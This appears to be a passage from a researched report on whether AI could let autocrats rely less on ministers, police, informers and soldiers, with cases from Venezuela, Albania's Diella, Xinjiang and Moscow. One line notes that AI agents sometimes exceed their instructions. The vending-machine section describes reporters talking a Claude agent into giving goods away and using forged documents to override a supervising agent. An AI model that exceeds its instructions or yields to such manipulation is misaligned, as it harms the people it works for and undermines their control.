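The most competent subordinates are often also the most dangerous to a ruler, so rulers who can't tell which ministers are plotting against them sometimes deliberately appoint less competent ones. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off. AI might ease it by giving a ruler competent help that has no ambition of its own. How much it helps would depend on how much of a minister's or manager's work AI can do, and on who controls the system.

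### Why rulers appoint mediocre ministers

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed the trade-off in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). Gehlbach credits them with the first formal model of it. In their model, a dictator's chief minister, or vizier, can betray him to a plotter in return for a reward. If the plot fails, the dictator kills the vizier. A competent vizier is better at judging which plotters will win, and so when betrayal is safe.

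Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all plotters are strong enough to win, and that betrayal is worth 50 to the vizier if it succeeds and −100 if it fails. A vizier who can't tell strong plotters from weak ones expects 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 100 = −25 from betrayal, so he stays loyal without extra pay. A vizier who judges plotters correctly nine times out of ten can wait for one who looks strong. He then expects 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35, and the dictator has to make loyalty worth at least that much to him. If his work is worth only 20 more than the less able vizier's, the dictator does better with the less able one.

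A secure dictator can safely employ the able vizier. If only one plotter in ten is strong, half of those who look strong to the able vizier are really weak, because weak plotters are so common. Betrayal is then worth −25 to him as well. The dictators who most need good ministers are therefore the least able to employ them safely. Promises and threats don't help much, because the vizier is rewarded only if the dictator keeps his word and punished only if the dictator survives.

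One of the two economists later called this a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), meaning that it shows roughly how things work but can't be used for precise forecasts. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) looks at what subordinates could earn elsewhere. An able official can expect a good job under the next ruler, so he has less reason to work hard to keep the current one in power.

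Some evidence from China fits the theory. Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim found in 2015 that good economic results helped provincial leaders win promotion mainly if they also had personal ties to a top politician. The economists suggest that these ties made able leaders safe to promote. But the ties may also have helped because patrons made sure their protégés' good results got noticed.

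An AI system as able as the best vizier, with nothing to gain from a coup, would spare the dictator the 35 he pays for loyalty. This assumes that the system does what he wants, which is doubtful because AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions. A ruler is more likely to give AI assistants to the ministers he already has. An assistant could help a loyal but mediocre minister run his department better. But the minister could also ask it which plotters are likely to win, and the answer could make him as dangerous as the able vizier. A ruler who saw this risk would want to read what his ministers ask their assistants.

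### What Venezuela lost with its oil managers

In 2002–03, able managers at Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, and much of their staff joined a general strike meant to force Hugo Chávez out. By January 2003, PDVSA's output had fallen by more than three-quarters from about three million barrels a day. Chávez restarted production with soldiers, retired employees and workers who had stayed, and fired about 18,000 people, nearly half of the company's staff.

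This worked politically. PDVSA's staff never went on strike against him again, the company's money paid for his social programmes, and he stayed in office until he died in 2013. In 2006 his oil minister, Rafael Ramírez, told managers that the company was "red, very red", the colour of Chávez's movement, and that anyone who disagreed should leave.

The company did much worse at producing oil. Outsiders estimated its output at about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2004, and output never returned to its old level, even when oil sold for more than $100 a barrel. By the early 2010s PDVSA had over 100,000 employees, more than twice as many as before the strike, although some worked in new businesses such as food distribution.

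The dismissals were one of several causes. Chávez also took so much of PDVSA's income that it had too little left for drilling and maintenance, and American sanctions later made things worse. The former staff's work abroad is better evidence of how much skill the company lost. Several former PDVSA managers ran Pacific Rubiales, which raised output from a heavy-oil field in Colombia roughly tenfold within a few years. Colombia also offered investors better terms, so the managers' skill doesn't explain all of that growth. But it does suggest that they had the kind of outside options Zakharov describes, and could risk defying a president.

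Chávez still needed skilled staff to keep PDVSA's computers running. PDVSA had outsourced its information systems to Intesa, a joint venture with an American contractor. When Intesa's employees joined the strike, PDVSA lost the use of many of its systems, and the remaining workers had to do much of the work by hand. More automation would have reduced the number of engineers Chávez needed, but it would have given more power to whoever could switch it off.

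Today's AI could have helped his inexperienced replacements by answering technical questions, planning maintenance and explaining sensor readings. It couldn't have repaired a pump, and it wouldn't have known how an old well behaved if the only engineer who knew had never written it down.

### How long a task can an AI agent do?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's figures from January 2026, this was three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and a little over three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By early 2026 it was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said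 that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

This is very fast progress, but a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system can do any job that takes an official 12 hours. Most of METR's tasks involve software, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. The human times come from people who were new to the problem, so they are closer to a contractor's times than to those of an employee who has known the files for ten years. The model also fails half the time at its 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon that METR publishes is much shorter.

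OpenAI's GDPval tests models on work closer to an official's. The models produce documents such as reports, plans and spreadsheets from 44 occupations, including some in government. Experts compare each document with a professional's without knowing which is which. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional in about 71% of comparisons. Each task includes the files the model needs and ends when it produces the document. Officials often have to find out which files exist and who wants to keep them hidden.

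Models can also do the technical part of a job well and still reach conclusions that experts reject. Kirgis and colleagues reported in July 2026 that agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

A ministry also has to join many tasks together. If a project needs ten steps, and a system gets each one right 80% of the time, all ten will be right only about 11% of the time unless somebody catches the mistakes. People make mistakes too, but in a good department, colleagues notice them. A government could use other AI agents to check the work, but this helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes.

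### Routine cases and drafting

Routine cases are the easiest part of an official's work to automate. Most applications for a permit or pension depend on a few facts and a written rule, and governments were processing them by computer long before language models. Language models can also read untidy letters and explain the rules to applicants.

But clerks also catch errors when they apply rules, as Australia's government learned from its Robodebt scheme. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used ordinary software to spread welfare recipients' yearly income evenly across the year, and demanded money back if the result didn't match what they had reported. Many of them had worked for only part of the year, so the averages were wrong. Officials used to investigate such mismatches before claiming a debt. A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from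 about 433,000 people.

Most evidence on drafting and analysis comes from AI assistants that civil servants use themselves. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months. They estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a working day.

The Department for Business and Trade examined its own trial of 1,000 AI assistant licences more closely. Users summarised reports faster and better than colleagues without the assistant. They made slides faster but worse, and analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. In its 2025 evaluation, the department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive.

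Models have improved a lot since then, so the spreadsheet result is probably out of date. The difficulty of turning saved minutes into a smaller workforce may last longer. Saving 26 minutes of everybody's day doesn't make any particular official unnecessary. The assistant complements officials until a ruler reorganises the work. He would have to do that before he could dismiss anyone, and he would usually need senior officials to tell him how.

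### Discretion and coordination

Officials have discretion when the rules don't settle a case, for example over which firm deserves an exemption or which inspection can wait. Rulers often want them to use it against opponents. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) considers an executive who wants to use a regulator against his enemies while appearing to follow the law. In an ordinary agency, he has to persuade many officers to interpret the rules selectively and give consistent reasons. Some will do it badly, and others may leak the instructions. If a language model reviews the cases instead, he needs far fewer accomplices, because it can process many cases and write a plausible justification for each.

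Peterson's argument rests on a formal model, not observed cases, and concerns democracies where a new government inherits the system. But it also applies to an autocrat, who would depend less on thousands of officials to carry out an unpopular policy.

Discretion would move from officials to the people who write the rules, define the data and decide what counts as an exception. These few designers would hold power that used to be spread across a whole agency, and a ruler who distrusts them may be worse off than before. Peterson also points out that insiders can learn to get around a system whose judgements are stable enough to defend, by revising a submission until it passes. He worries about presidents getting around the law this way, but a minister could get around his ruler in the same way.

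Agencies also have to work together, even when their ministers are rivals. A new port might need land from the agriculture ministry, power from the energy ministry and customs officers from the finance ministry. An AI agent could draw up the schedule, follow each ministry's progress and tell the ruler within hours which one was causing a delay. This could improve his control a lot, but he would still have to make the agriculture minister release the land, and he may need that minister's support.

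If the ruler let the agent settle such disputes itself, ministers would try to fool it. In a small experiment in late 2025, Anthropic and a partner let a version of Anthropic's model Claude run a vending machine in the offices of The Wall Street Journal. Reporters talked it into giving everything away. When a second AI agent, acting as chief executive, tried to restore prices, a reporter produced forged board documents stripping that agent of its authority, and the machine went back to giving things away. Newer models are probably harder to fool, but ministers have far more to gain than the reporters did, and they can issue real official documents instead of forging them.

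### What governments have announced

The United Arab Emirates has some of the most ambitious plans for using AI in government. In April 2025 its cabinet approved an office that would use AI to help draft and update laws, and expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates, plans to automate all its government processes by 2027. In October 2025 it introduced what it called the world's first AI public servant, which handles recurring jobs for residents such as renewing licences and paying bills. These are routine cases with clear rules, where AI agents are most likely to work well. Neither the 70% forecast nor the 2027 target measures how many officials the government has been able to do without.

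In China, dozens of local governments adopted language models within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. The Futian district of Shenzhen introduced 70 "digital employees" for 240 kinds of task. By the district's own account, they corrected the format of official documents with more than 95% accuracy and cut review time by 90%, though formatting is one of an official's easier tasks. Futian assigned each digital employee a human guardian who is responsible for its work.

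Beijing was promoting AI, so local officials had good reason to advertise their success. In October 2025, the central government issued guidance that agencies should treat the models as assistants and avoid "digital formalism", which roughly means installing technology for show. It seems to have suspected that some of these projects existed mainly to impress it.

### Diella, Albania's AI minister

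Albania went further than either country, at least on paper. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that an AI system called Diella ("sun" in Albanian) would join his cabinet and oversee all public procurement contracts. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

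Albania is a democracy, but Rama praised Diella for the qualities that Egorov and Sonin's dictator would want in a vizier. "She is my daughter," he said in remarks quoted by the journalist Nicole Anliker, "and she is very loyal to her father." He often calls Albania a country of cousins, and Diella has no relatives to favour. But in El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026), Rama says that the government is delegating only fast data processing to Diella, not final decisions.

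Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services. Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, which draws on reporting by The New York Times, credits the chatbot with ending an old system of bribes for quick documents and appointments. Comparing bids for public contracts is much harder. Officials can tailor a tender to one company before any bids arrive, and rivals can agree on their prices in private. An honest evaluator who sees only the paperwork may judge the bids correctly and still award a rigged contract.

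The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and runs it. In December 2025 the authorities placed the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest. Prosecutors suspected them of belonging to a criminal group that rigged public tenders, and the operation led to measures against eight people in all, Tirana Times reported.

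*Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, 2026) summarises an August 2026 report on the case by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), an international network of investigative journalists. According to the report, prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property and cash. When OCCRP published its report, prosecutors had charged the director, her deputy and two business owners but had not indicted any of them. No court has convicted them. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

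There is also no sign that anyone used Diella itself for corruption. In December 2025 Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of Russia's lower house of parliament, claimed at a meeting attended by Vladimir Putin that an AI minister in an EU country had been stealing. The Russian news site Holod traced the story to a Croatian satirical website, and Albania isn't in the EU.

The investigation still exposes a weakness in Rama's argument, which is that the people who maintain Diella have relatives even though Diella does not. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, asked whether its makers could have set it up to approve dubious contracts or give the government unreliable data. A bidder who once had to bribe a different group of officials for every tender might now need to bribe only one person with access to the system. However, a government could also monitor one system more easily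 than hundreds of officials, provided it had independent experts to do so.

A year after the appointment, Diella's role in public tenders was still unclear. When the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network looked into it in September 2026, the head of Albania's procurement agency said the project was still in development and its technical specifications had only just been drafted. Diella has no staff or budget of its own, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* in the Uruguayan newspaper El País. The opposition has asked the Constitutional Court who is responsible for any decisions Diella makes.

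Meanwhile, prosecutors had accused Rama's deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, of violating equality in public tenders, though she has not been convicted either. El País reported in February 2026 that Rama refused to let parliament lift her immunity. As with politically protected taxpayers, even with better detection, someone would still have had to decide whether to pursue an ally.

In November 2026 Diella presented a new system of centralised procurement in a video message. Albania's public broadcaster ran headlines alongside its report, Kalemi (2026), *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, announcing a second virtual assistant, called Gjoni, and quoting Rama as saying that public procurement would get its own administration.

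## Can AI surveillance replace police and informers?

In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and roughly 189,000 unofficial informers in a country of 16 million. They opened letters, listened to telephone calls and recorded what people said to colleagues, neighbours and sometimes spouses. A service like this is expensive and hard to control. Informers exaggerate to please their handlers or denounce people they dislike, and a security chief who decides what the ruler hears can become a threat to the ruler.

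Surveillance involves four jobs: collecting data, identifying the person behind a face or a phone number, judging whether that person is a threat, and acting on that judgment by warning, questioning or detaining them. The most detailed evidence on how AI changes these jobs comes from China, and it seems mixed. Nationally, police forces hired fewer people after they bought facial recognition. But in Xinjiang, the authorities recruited tens of thousands of extra police while building an exceptionally intrusive surveillance system.

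### Facial recognition and protest

Facial-recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and looks for the closest match in a database, such as one of identity-card photographs. It can identify someone in a crowd, which previously required an officer who knew him or many hours of comparing pictures.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied what happened when Chinese police bought this software. They searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013–19 for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition firms. In one contract, a city police force in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. To measure unrest, they used 9,267 protests, public demands and threats from 2014–20 in GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports.

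Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When a prefecture (an area usually centred on a city) had roughly 18 more incidents of unrest, purchases rose by roughly 0.7 contracts in the next quarter. These figures are based on the study's averages and correspond to a rise of one standard deviation in unrest and about 0.20 standard deviations in purchases. Purchases of high-resolution cameras also rose. There was little increase before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

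It is harder to tell whether the software reduced unrest, because the places that bought the most had the most unrest, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which the police can't control. They predicted when each prefecture was likely to see unrest, using a statistical procedure that chose among combinations of 18 weather measurements and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. They then checked whether weather that favored protest led to less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition.

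A one-standard-deviation increase in AI cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by a quarter. To take an invented example, if such weather normally raised the number of incidents in a city from four to eight, it would raise the number only to seven with the extra AI. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, perhaps because somebody still had to recognise the people in the pictures.

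Facial recognition in hospitals, banks and schools had no clear effect either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run cities buying more technology. But unlike the weather, the amount of AI wasn't random, and police who bought more of it may also have recruited more informers or visited more activists, which the contracts wouldn't show. The basic estimate also narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, though versions that account for differences in population meet it.

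The unrest data have a weakness too, since GDELT contains only what journalists report. If better surveillance also makes witnesses afraid to talk to journalists, recorded unrest will fall more than real unrest. Beraja and colleagues reply that China has generally not censored news of local unrest, and that the results are similar for protests (only about a quarter of the recorded incidents), demands and threats, which differ in sensitivity. This makes censorship a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

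A year after buying the software, police forces hired significantly fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits went into desk jobs. The software therefore seems to substitute for patrol officers and complement the staff who analyse its results. These figures cover only new recruits, so they don't show that any police force shrank. They also provide little evidence about police leaders. A police chief who needs fewer patrol officers still commands the rest, and his agency now owns the system that identifies protesters.

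The purchases also helped the firms that made the software. Within two years of a first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a firm produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, many of them for commercial customers. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. Rulers who buy surveillance software from domestic firms may therefore get better systems later, as may rulers abroad.

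### Home visits and checkpoints in Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in the far north-west of China, is home to the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples. In 2016 its police began setting up the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines information about residents and sends officials lists of people to investigate. The platform's sources include cameras, checkpoints, devices that detect nearby phones, and bank and health records, according to Human Rights Watch's February 2018 report *China*.

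Human Rights Watch also obtained a copy of the phone app that officials used with the platform, and a German security company reverse-engineered it. The resulting Human Rights Watch report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*, shows that people did much of the work by hand. Officials typed in residents' height, blood type, political affiliation and car colour, and noted whether residents used any of 51 internet tools considered suspicious, including WhatsApp.

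They gathered much of this in people's homes. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials and state employees to visit and watch families, in some cases every day. One businessman had to report on a form how many times a day he prayed, information that a street camera couldn't have recorded.

The platform's analysis seems to have been crude. Much of it followed simple rules, such as flagging for investigation anyone who drove a car registered to somebody else. A police researcher described a similar system in the same region that raised an alert if a farmer who usually bought 5 kilos of fertiliser suddenly bought 15. An officer then had to go and find out why. Human Rights Watch could not examine the central system, which may have done more advanced analysis. But *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), a comparison of six surveillance systems from around the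 world, also concluded from investigative reports that Xinjiang combined advanced image recognition with simple rules for detention.

Every alert created work for officials, who were supposed to follow it up the same day. According to the University of British Columbia, which hosts translations of official documents from Xinjiang, a leaked document records that the platform flagged 24,412 people in one week of June 2017. The authorities detained 706 of them as criminals and sent 15,683 to "education and training", the official term for internment in camps. If each case took two officers half a day, that week's list would have kept nearly 5,000 officers busy full-time, not counting the work of guarding the camps. One official wrote that colleagues had worked until their eyes were red.

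Xinjiang's authorities recruited many more security staff. *Xinjiang's Rapidly Evolving Security State* (Zenz and Leibold, 2017) counted 31,687 advertised security jobs in 2016, more than three times as many as the year before. Of these, 89% were connected with new street-corner police stations. A later count for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, found 90,866 in the year to July 2017. Not every advertised job leads to a hire, though in comparable data 80–90% of them did. *Policing East Turkistan*, a report by the Uyghur rights group UHRP, cites a conservative estimate that Xinjiang had 478 police per 100,000 people in 2017, compared with 212 nationally. Cameras created some of the new jobs. In 2014 the region advertised for the first time for staff to watch surveillance footage.

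But a ruler who needs many people doesn't necessarily need elites. More than half of the security jobs that Xinjiang advertised between 2012 and 2016 were for assistant police and similar staff, mostly on short, poorly paid contracts. An assistant whose app listed whom to visit and what to ask didn't need to know the neighbourhood, and his superiors could easily replace him. The ruler's wage bill may rise under such a system while the rents he pays to people with local knowledge fall.

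The app also helped superiors watch their subordinates. It recorded an officer's location when he submitted information and scored officials on how well they completed their tasks. A supervisor could therefore check that a home visit had taken place, but not whether the answers were true. The campaign also targeted officials whom the authorities considered disloyal. An official afraid of looking lenient had good reason to report too many suspects, which would have made the ruler's information worse.

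### Why police hiring fell in one case and rose in the other

Ordinary Chinese police forces mainly wanted to discourage a small number of likely protesters. But Xinjiang's authorities collected data on everybody and treated people as suspicious if they avoided the front door or used more electricity than usual. In official reports, they instructed staff to detain everyone "who ought to be taken". When the definition of a suspect is this broad, better surveillance finds more suspects, and the police need more people to deal with them.

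The two systems also got their data differently. Facial recognition can reuse identity photographs that the state already has, so adding another million faces takes little extra labour. But someone has to go door to door to ask about prayer, relatives abroad and relations with neighbours.

A third difference is how much labour is needed after the system flags someone. Facial recognition can reduce unrest without an arrest if people stay at home because they know the police could identify them. Xinjiang's platform triggered visits, interrogations and detention, which all require staff. Deterrence needs far less labour than mass internment, as long as people believe the threat.

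None of this shows that the platform caused the hiring. Chen Quanguo, who had expanded policing in Tibet, became Xinjiang's party secretary in August 2016, the same month the first known purchase notices for the platform appeared. He probably wanted both the platform and the police for the same campaign, and the campaign might have needed even more people without the platform. Xinjiang would also have had little influence on Beraja and colleagues' results, which average over prefectures across China and leave out contracts signed by provincial governments. In Xinjiang, the provincial government signed almost 40% of the contracts.

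China still uses informers elsewhere too. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei estimated from local governments' figures that around 1% of the population acts as informants. In *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen describe a merger of digital technology with grassroots organisations. Unlike a camera, an informer can hear a conversation between people who have left their phones at home and ask them what they meant. But an informer may also invent a conspiracy to get a neighbour into trouble.

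### From public services to arrests

Surveillance may also change how a ruler deals with discontent. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) considers a ruler who struggles to tell radicals, who might organise a protest, from moderates, who would only join one. If he can't tell them apart, he can keep the moderates content with public services, which Xu calls co-optation (providing benefits in return for support). If surveillance shows him who the radicals are, he can arrest them instead and spend less on everyone else.

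Suppose, with invented numbers, that a county has 100 radicals and 9,900 moderates, and that the ruler can keep the moderates from protesting by spending 100,000 on clinics and roads. If a surveillance system costing 30,000 finds all the radicals, and jailing each one costs 200, he can jail them all for a total of 50,000, half the cost of the clinics and roads. But if the system finds only a few of the radicals, the rest can still organise a protest, and he is better off building the clinics and roads.

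Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, which gave Chinese police population databases, identity tracking, internet monitoring and later street cameras. Counties completed it at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had it with changes over the same period in counties that didn't. After a county completed it, arrests of political activists and spending on public security rose. Welfare provision, investment in agriculture and other public goods fell.

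The government may have installed the system first where it expected trouble, in which case arrests might have risen anyway. Xu got similar results after matching counties with similar histories, but matching can't account for what officials privately knew. Much of the project also predates modern AI, so the findings apply to better information in general.

The example of the Gulf states suggests that a ruler with plenty of revenue might still pay his people to stay quiet. Xu's results suggest that surveillance makes it more attractive to arrest the most troublesome of them instead. But the money then goes to the security services, so the ruler comes to depend less on popular goodwill and more on the people who make the arrests. Xu's theory also concerns citizens excluded from power, so it gives no reason to think a ruler would stop paying his generals.

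Arrests and monitoring may not keep people quiet indefinitely. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025), a paper on China still under review, argues that surveillance makes people obey everyday rules, but that the effect fades as they get used to being watched and learn what they can get away with. Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* uses a theoretical model to argue that surveillance can encourage dissent by giving citizens an opportunity to coordinate.

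### Moscow's metro and police language models

Moscow's metro has a facial-recognition system called Sfera. Sania and colleagues report that the authorities presented it as a modern way for passengers to pay, and that it also draws on passport and public-service records. By 2022 police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Many past protesters also described being arrested shortly before major holidays, when no demonstration was yet planned. A 2022 Russian law on biometric data exempts police and intelligence agencies from its restrictions.

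Millions of people use the metro, so the system collects faces without anyone visiting their homes. It can replace the plain-clothes officers who once followed known activists around the city. But the police already knew whom they wanted, so the software only had to find those people. It is much less useful against someone who has never protested. An officer also still has to make the arrest at the station.

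Language models could take over some of the desk work that facial recognition created. Chinese police increasingly use models such as DeepSeek's to search large amounts of case data, according to a University of Oxford project on technology and justice. In January 2025 a detective in Kunshan, near Shanghai, claimed that AI had helped his force resolve 609 cases of telephone and online fraud. In one case, AI traced 87 linked accounts and helped catch nine suspects in three days. He said this would normally have taken five or six officers two weeks.

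This is the police's own account. Fraud also suits AI well because victims come forward and the money leaves a trail, while political files contain more rumour and opinion. A model can process thousands of home-visit reports and connect details that a simple rule would miss, but it can't detect whether an officer invented something to meet a target. ASPI reports that China's Communist Party already uses AI to suppress dissent before it starts. ASPI's Fergus Ryan also warns, in Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), about AI that recommends sentences in courts that aren't independent. One mistaken entry could then affect a case from the first alert to the prison term.

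As with predictions of strikes, even a very accurate model would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 people in a city of one million are planning a protest, and the model catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The police get a list of 90 organisers and about 10,000 innocent people. If a second model screens the files and clears nine-tenths of the innocent people, about 1,000 of them remain. The ruler would still need officers to work out who is innocent, or guards and prisons to detain everyone left on the list.

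Officials may also stop checking the system's output. Israel's military used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza and said that analysts verified each target. According to investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues, analysts spent only about 20 seconds on each, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. An official can therefore remain formally responsible for a judgement that the system has in practice already made.

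Software can also do some of the enforcement, by freezing a bank account or refusing someone a train ticket. In June 2022 people who had lost access to their savings in rural banks travelled to Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, to protest. Their Covid health codes, which they needed to enter public places and use transport, turned red. City investigators later found that officials had turned the codes of 1,317 depositors red, and punished five of those responsible. The red codes kept many people away without police having to physically stop them, but on 10 July hundreds of depositors still gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch. Men in plain clothes beat some of them and dragged them away.

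## Can machines replace soldiers who might refuse orders?

The men in plain clothes in Zhengzhou faced only a few hundred people, but police and security agencies usually lack the numbers, equipment and training to stop a crowd of several tens of thousands. A ruler then has to call in the army to disperse it. *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (Svolik 2012) calls soldiers any dictator's "repressive agent of last resort". But soldiers may refuse to fire, and an army that can defeat such a crowd can also remove the ruler. Machines that always obeyed him could protect him from both dangers, but only if they didn't depend on the same soldiers.

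### The guardianship dilemma

Any force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. The ruler can keep the army weak and risk losing to a rebellion, or strengthen it and risk a coup.

*Contracting on Violence* (Svolik 2013) argues that rulers who need soldiers for repression have to give the army political influence in return. When the opposition is large, organised and possibly violent, only the army can defeat it, and officers use this to demand control over their own affairs and a say in policy. How much they get depends on how badly the ruler needs them. Tunisia's presidents relied on the police and kept the army small, badly equipped and out of politics, which worked until the uprising of 2010–11 overwhelmed the police.

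Cuba's army, by contrast, became indispensable for suppressing disorder. In 1936 President Miguel Mariano Gómez criticised its budget and vetoed a bill to expand its role in rural schools. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach Gómez, and it did so because it feared a coup. Between these extremes, Svolik expects brinkmanship, in which officers threaten to intervene, the government tests whether they mean it, and a coup happens when one side goes too far.

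McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, object that a general who seizes power also inherits the ruler's enemies. In their model, supreme power is worth 1 to the general, death or prison is worth 0, and his position under the present ruler is worth b. A coup succeeds with probability p and costs him c. Whoever rules, the general's army then defeats the outside threat with probability q. Loyalty is therefore worth qb to him and a coup is worth pq − c, so he stays loyal if

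q(p − b) ≤ c.

A more serious outside threat lowers q, which makes loyalty more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the army is three times as strong as the ruler's own guard, b is 0.4 and c is 0.1. The model sets each side's chance of winning equal to its share of their combined strength, so p is 0.75. With no outside threat, a coup is worth 0.65 to the army and loyalty is worth 0.4. If an enemy three times as strong as the army is approaching, q falls to 0.25. Loyalty is then worth 0.1, slightly more than a coup, which is worth about 0.09.

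An army becomes dangerous to a ruler when he overestimates the enemy. If he arms his generals for a big rebellion and they know it is a small one, they have the means for a coup and little reason not to attempt it. McMahon and Slantchev think generals often do know more than the ruler, because assessing threats is their job. If the ruler also knows how strong the enemy is, a strong enemy doesn't by itself make the army dangerous to him.

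The model assumes that the general loses everything if the threat wins. That assumption fits an invasion better than a crowd demanding an election. Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army can also betray a ruler by doing nothing when people rise against him. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so its officers have little reason to save the ruler.

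Machines could deter the general from a coup without replacing his army, though this would not make him more willing to fire on a crowd. If machines made the ruler's guard four times as strong, the general's chance of winning a coup would fall from 75% to 43%, and he would stay loyal even with no outside enemy.

### How often armies refuse

*Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) identifies 40 cases between 1946 and 2014 in which mostly peaceful protesters demanded a dictator's departure, the police failed to stop them and his survival came to depend on the army. The army used large-scale violence against the protesters in 19 cases, stayed in barracks or sided with them in 15, and staged a coup in six.

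Rulers lost power within a year in 19 of the 21 cases where the army turned against them or failed to defend them. But they also lost power in 12 of the 19 cases where the army did use violence, most often because of pressure from within their own coalition. An army of perfectly obedient machines would therefore not have guaranteed a ruler's survival. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of refusal, since officers are more likely to abandon a ruler who already looks likely to lose power.

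In *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria*, Grewal (2023) studied soldiers' reasons for refusing orders during an uprising. He used Facebook advertisements to recruit 2,235 people who said they were current or former members of the Algerian military. Of these, 73.5% expected the military to refuse an order to repress the protesters, and 10.5% expected it to agree. People who answer an advertisement aren't a representative sample, and about two-thirds of the respondents had already left the military. Their expectations still matter, because a soldier who thinks the rest of his unit will refuse is less likely to shoot.

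The Algerian protesters were peaceful and chanted that the army and the people were brothers. Because the army used conscripts, some soldiers may really have had brothers in the crowd. Grewal credits these tactics for much of the army's restraint, along with the memory of a civil war in the 1990s that had killed more than 200,000 people. Neither the tactics nor the memory would affect a machine. The army's self-interest also mattered. Reminding some respondents that the opposition wanted democratic control of the armed forces made them more likely to expect repression.

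Conscription doesn't reliably protect protesters. *Divided loyalty* (Margulies and Johnson, 2025) used daily data on protests around the world. The data covered more than 36,000 protest events from 1997 to 2015, and conscript armies were no less likely than volunteer armies to respond with violence, according to Good Authority's *Why Iran's conscript army didn't side with protesters* (2026). Iran has conscription, but its authorities crushed the protests of December 2025 and January 2026 and admitted to several thousand deaths. They seem to have been reluctant to use the regular army. Iranians more often blame the Basij, a paramilitary force that recruits partly through intelligence officers' personal networks and trains its members to be loyal.

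Rulers can therefore already replace soldiers who might refuse orders with people who probably won't. A ruler who has a force like the Basij would gain less from machines than one who depends on an ordinary army. But a loyal paramilitary force expects pay and privileges, and it can become another guardian he has to fear.

### The people behind each machine

How much a machine reduces the possibility of refusal depends on who decides to fire. A person steers and fires a remotely operated weapon while watching a screen. A partly autonomous weapon can drive, fly or follow a target by itself, but a person chooses or approves the target. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone's approval, although somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as a target.

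Ukraine provides the most evidence on how many people such weapons need, though most of it concerns remotely operated ones. Ukrainian forces carried out 24,500 missions with ground robots in the first quarter of 2026, according to KATC's *Ukraine's ground robots now running 9,000 missions a month* (2026), and more than 25,000 in August alone, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Many of these robots deliver supplies or bring back the wounded, but some carry weapons.

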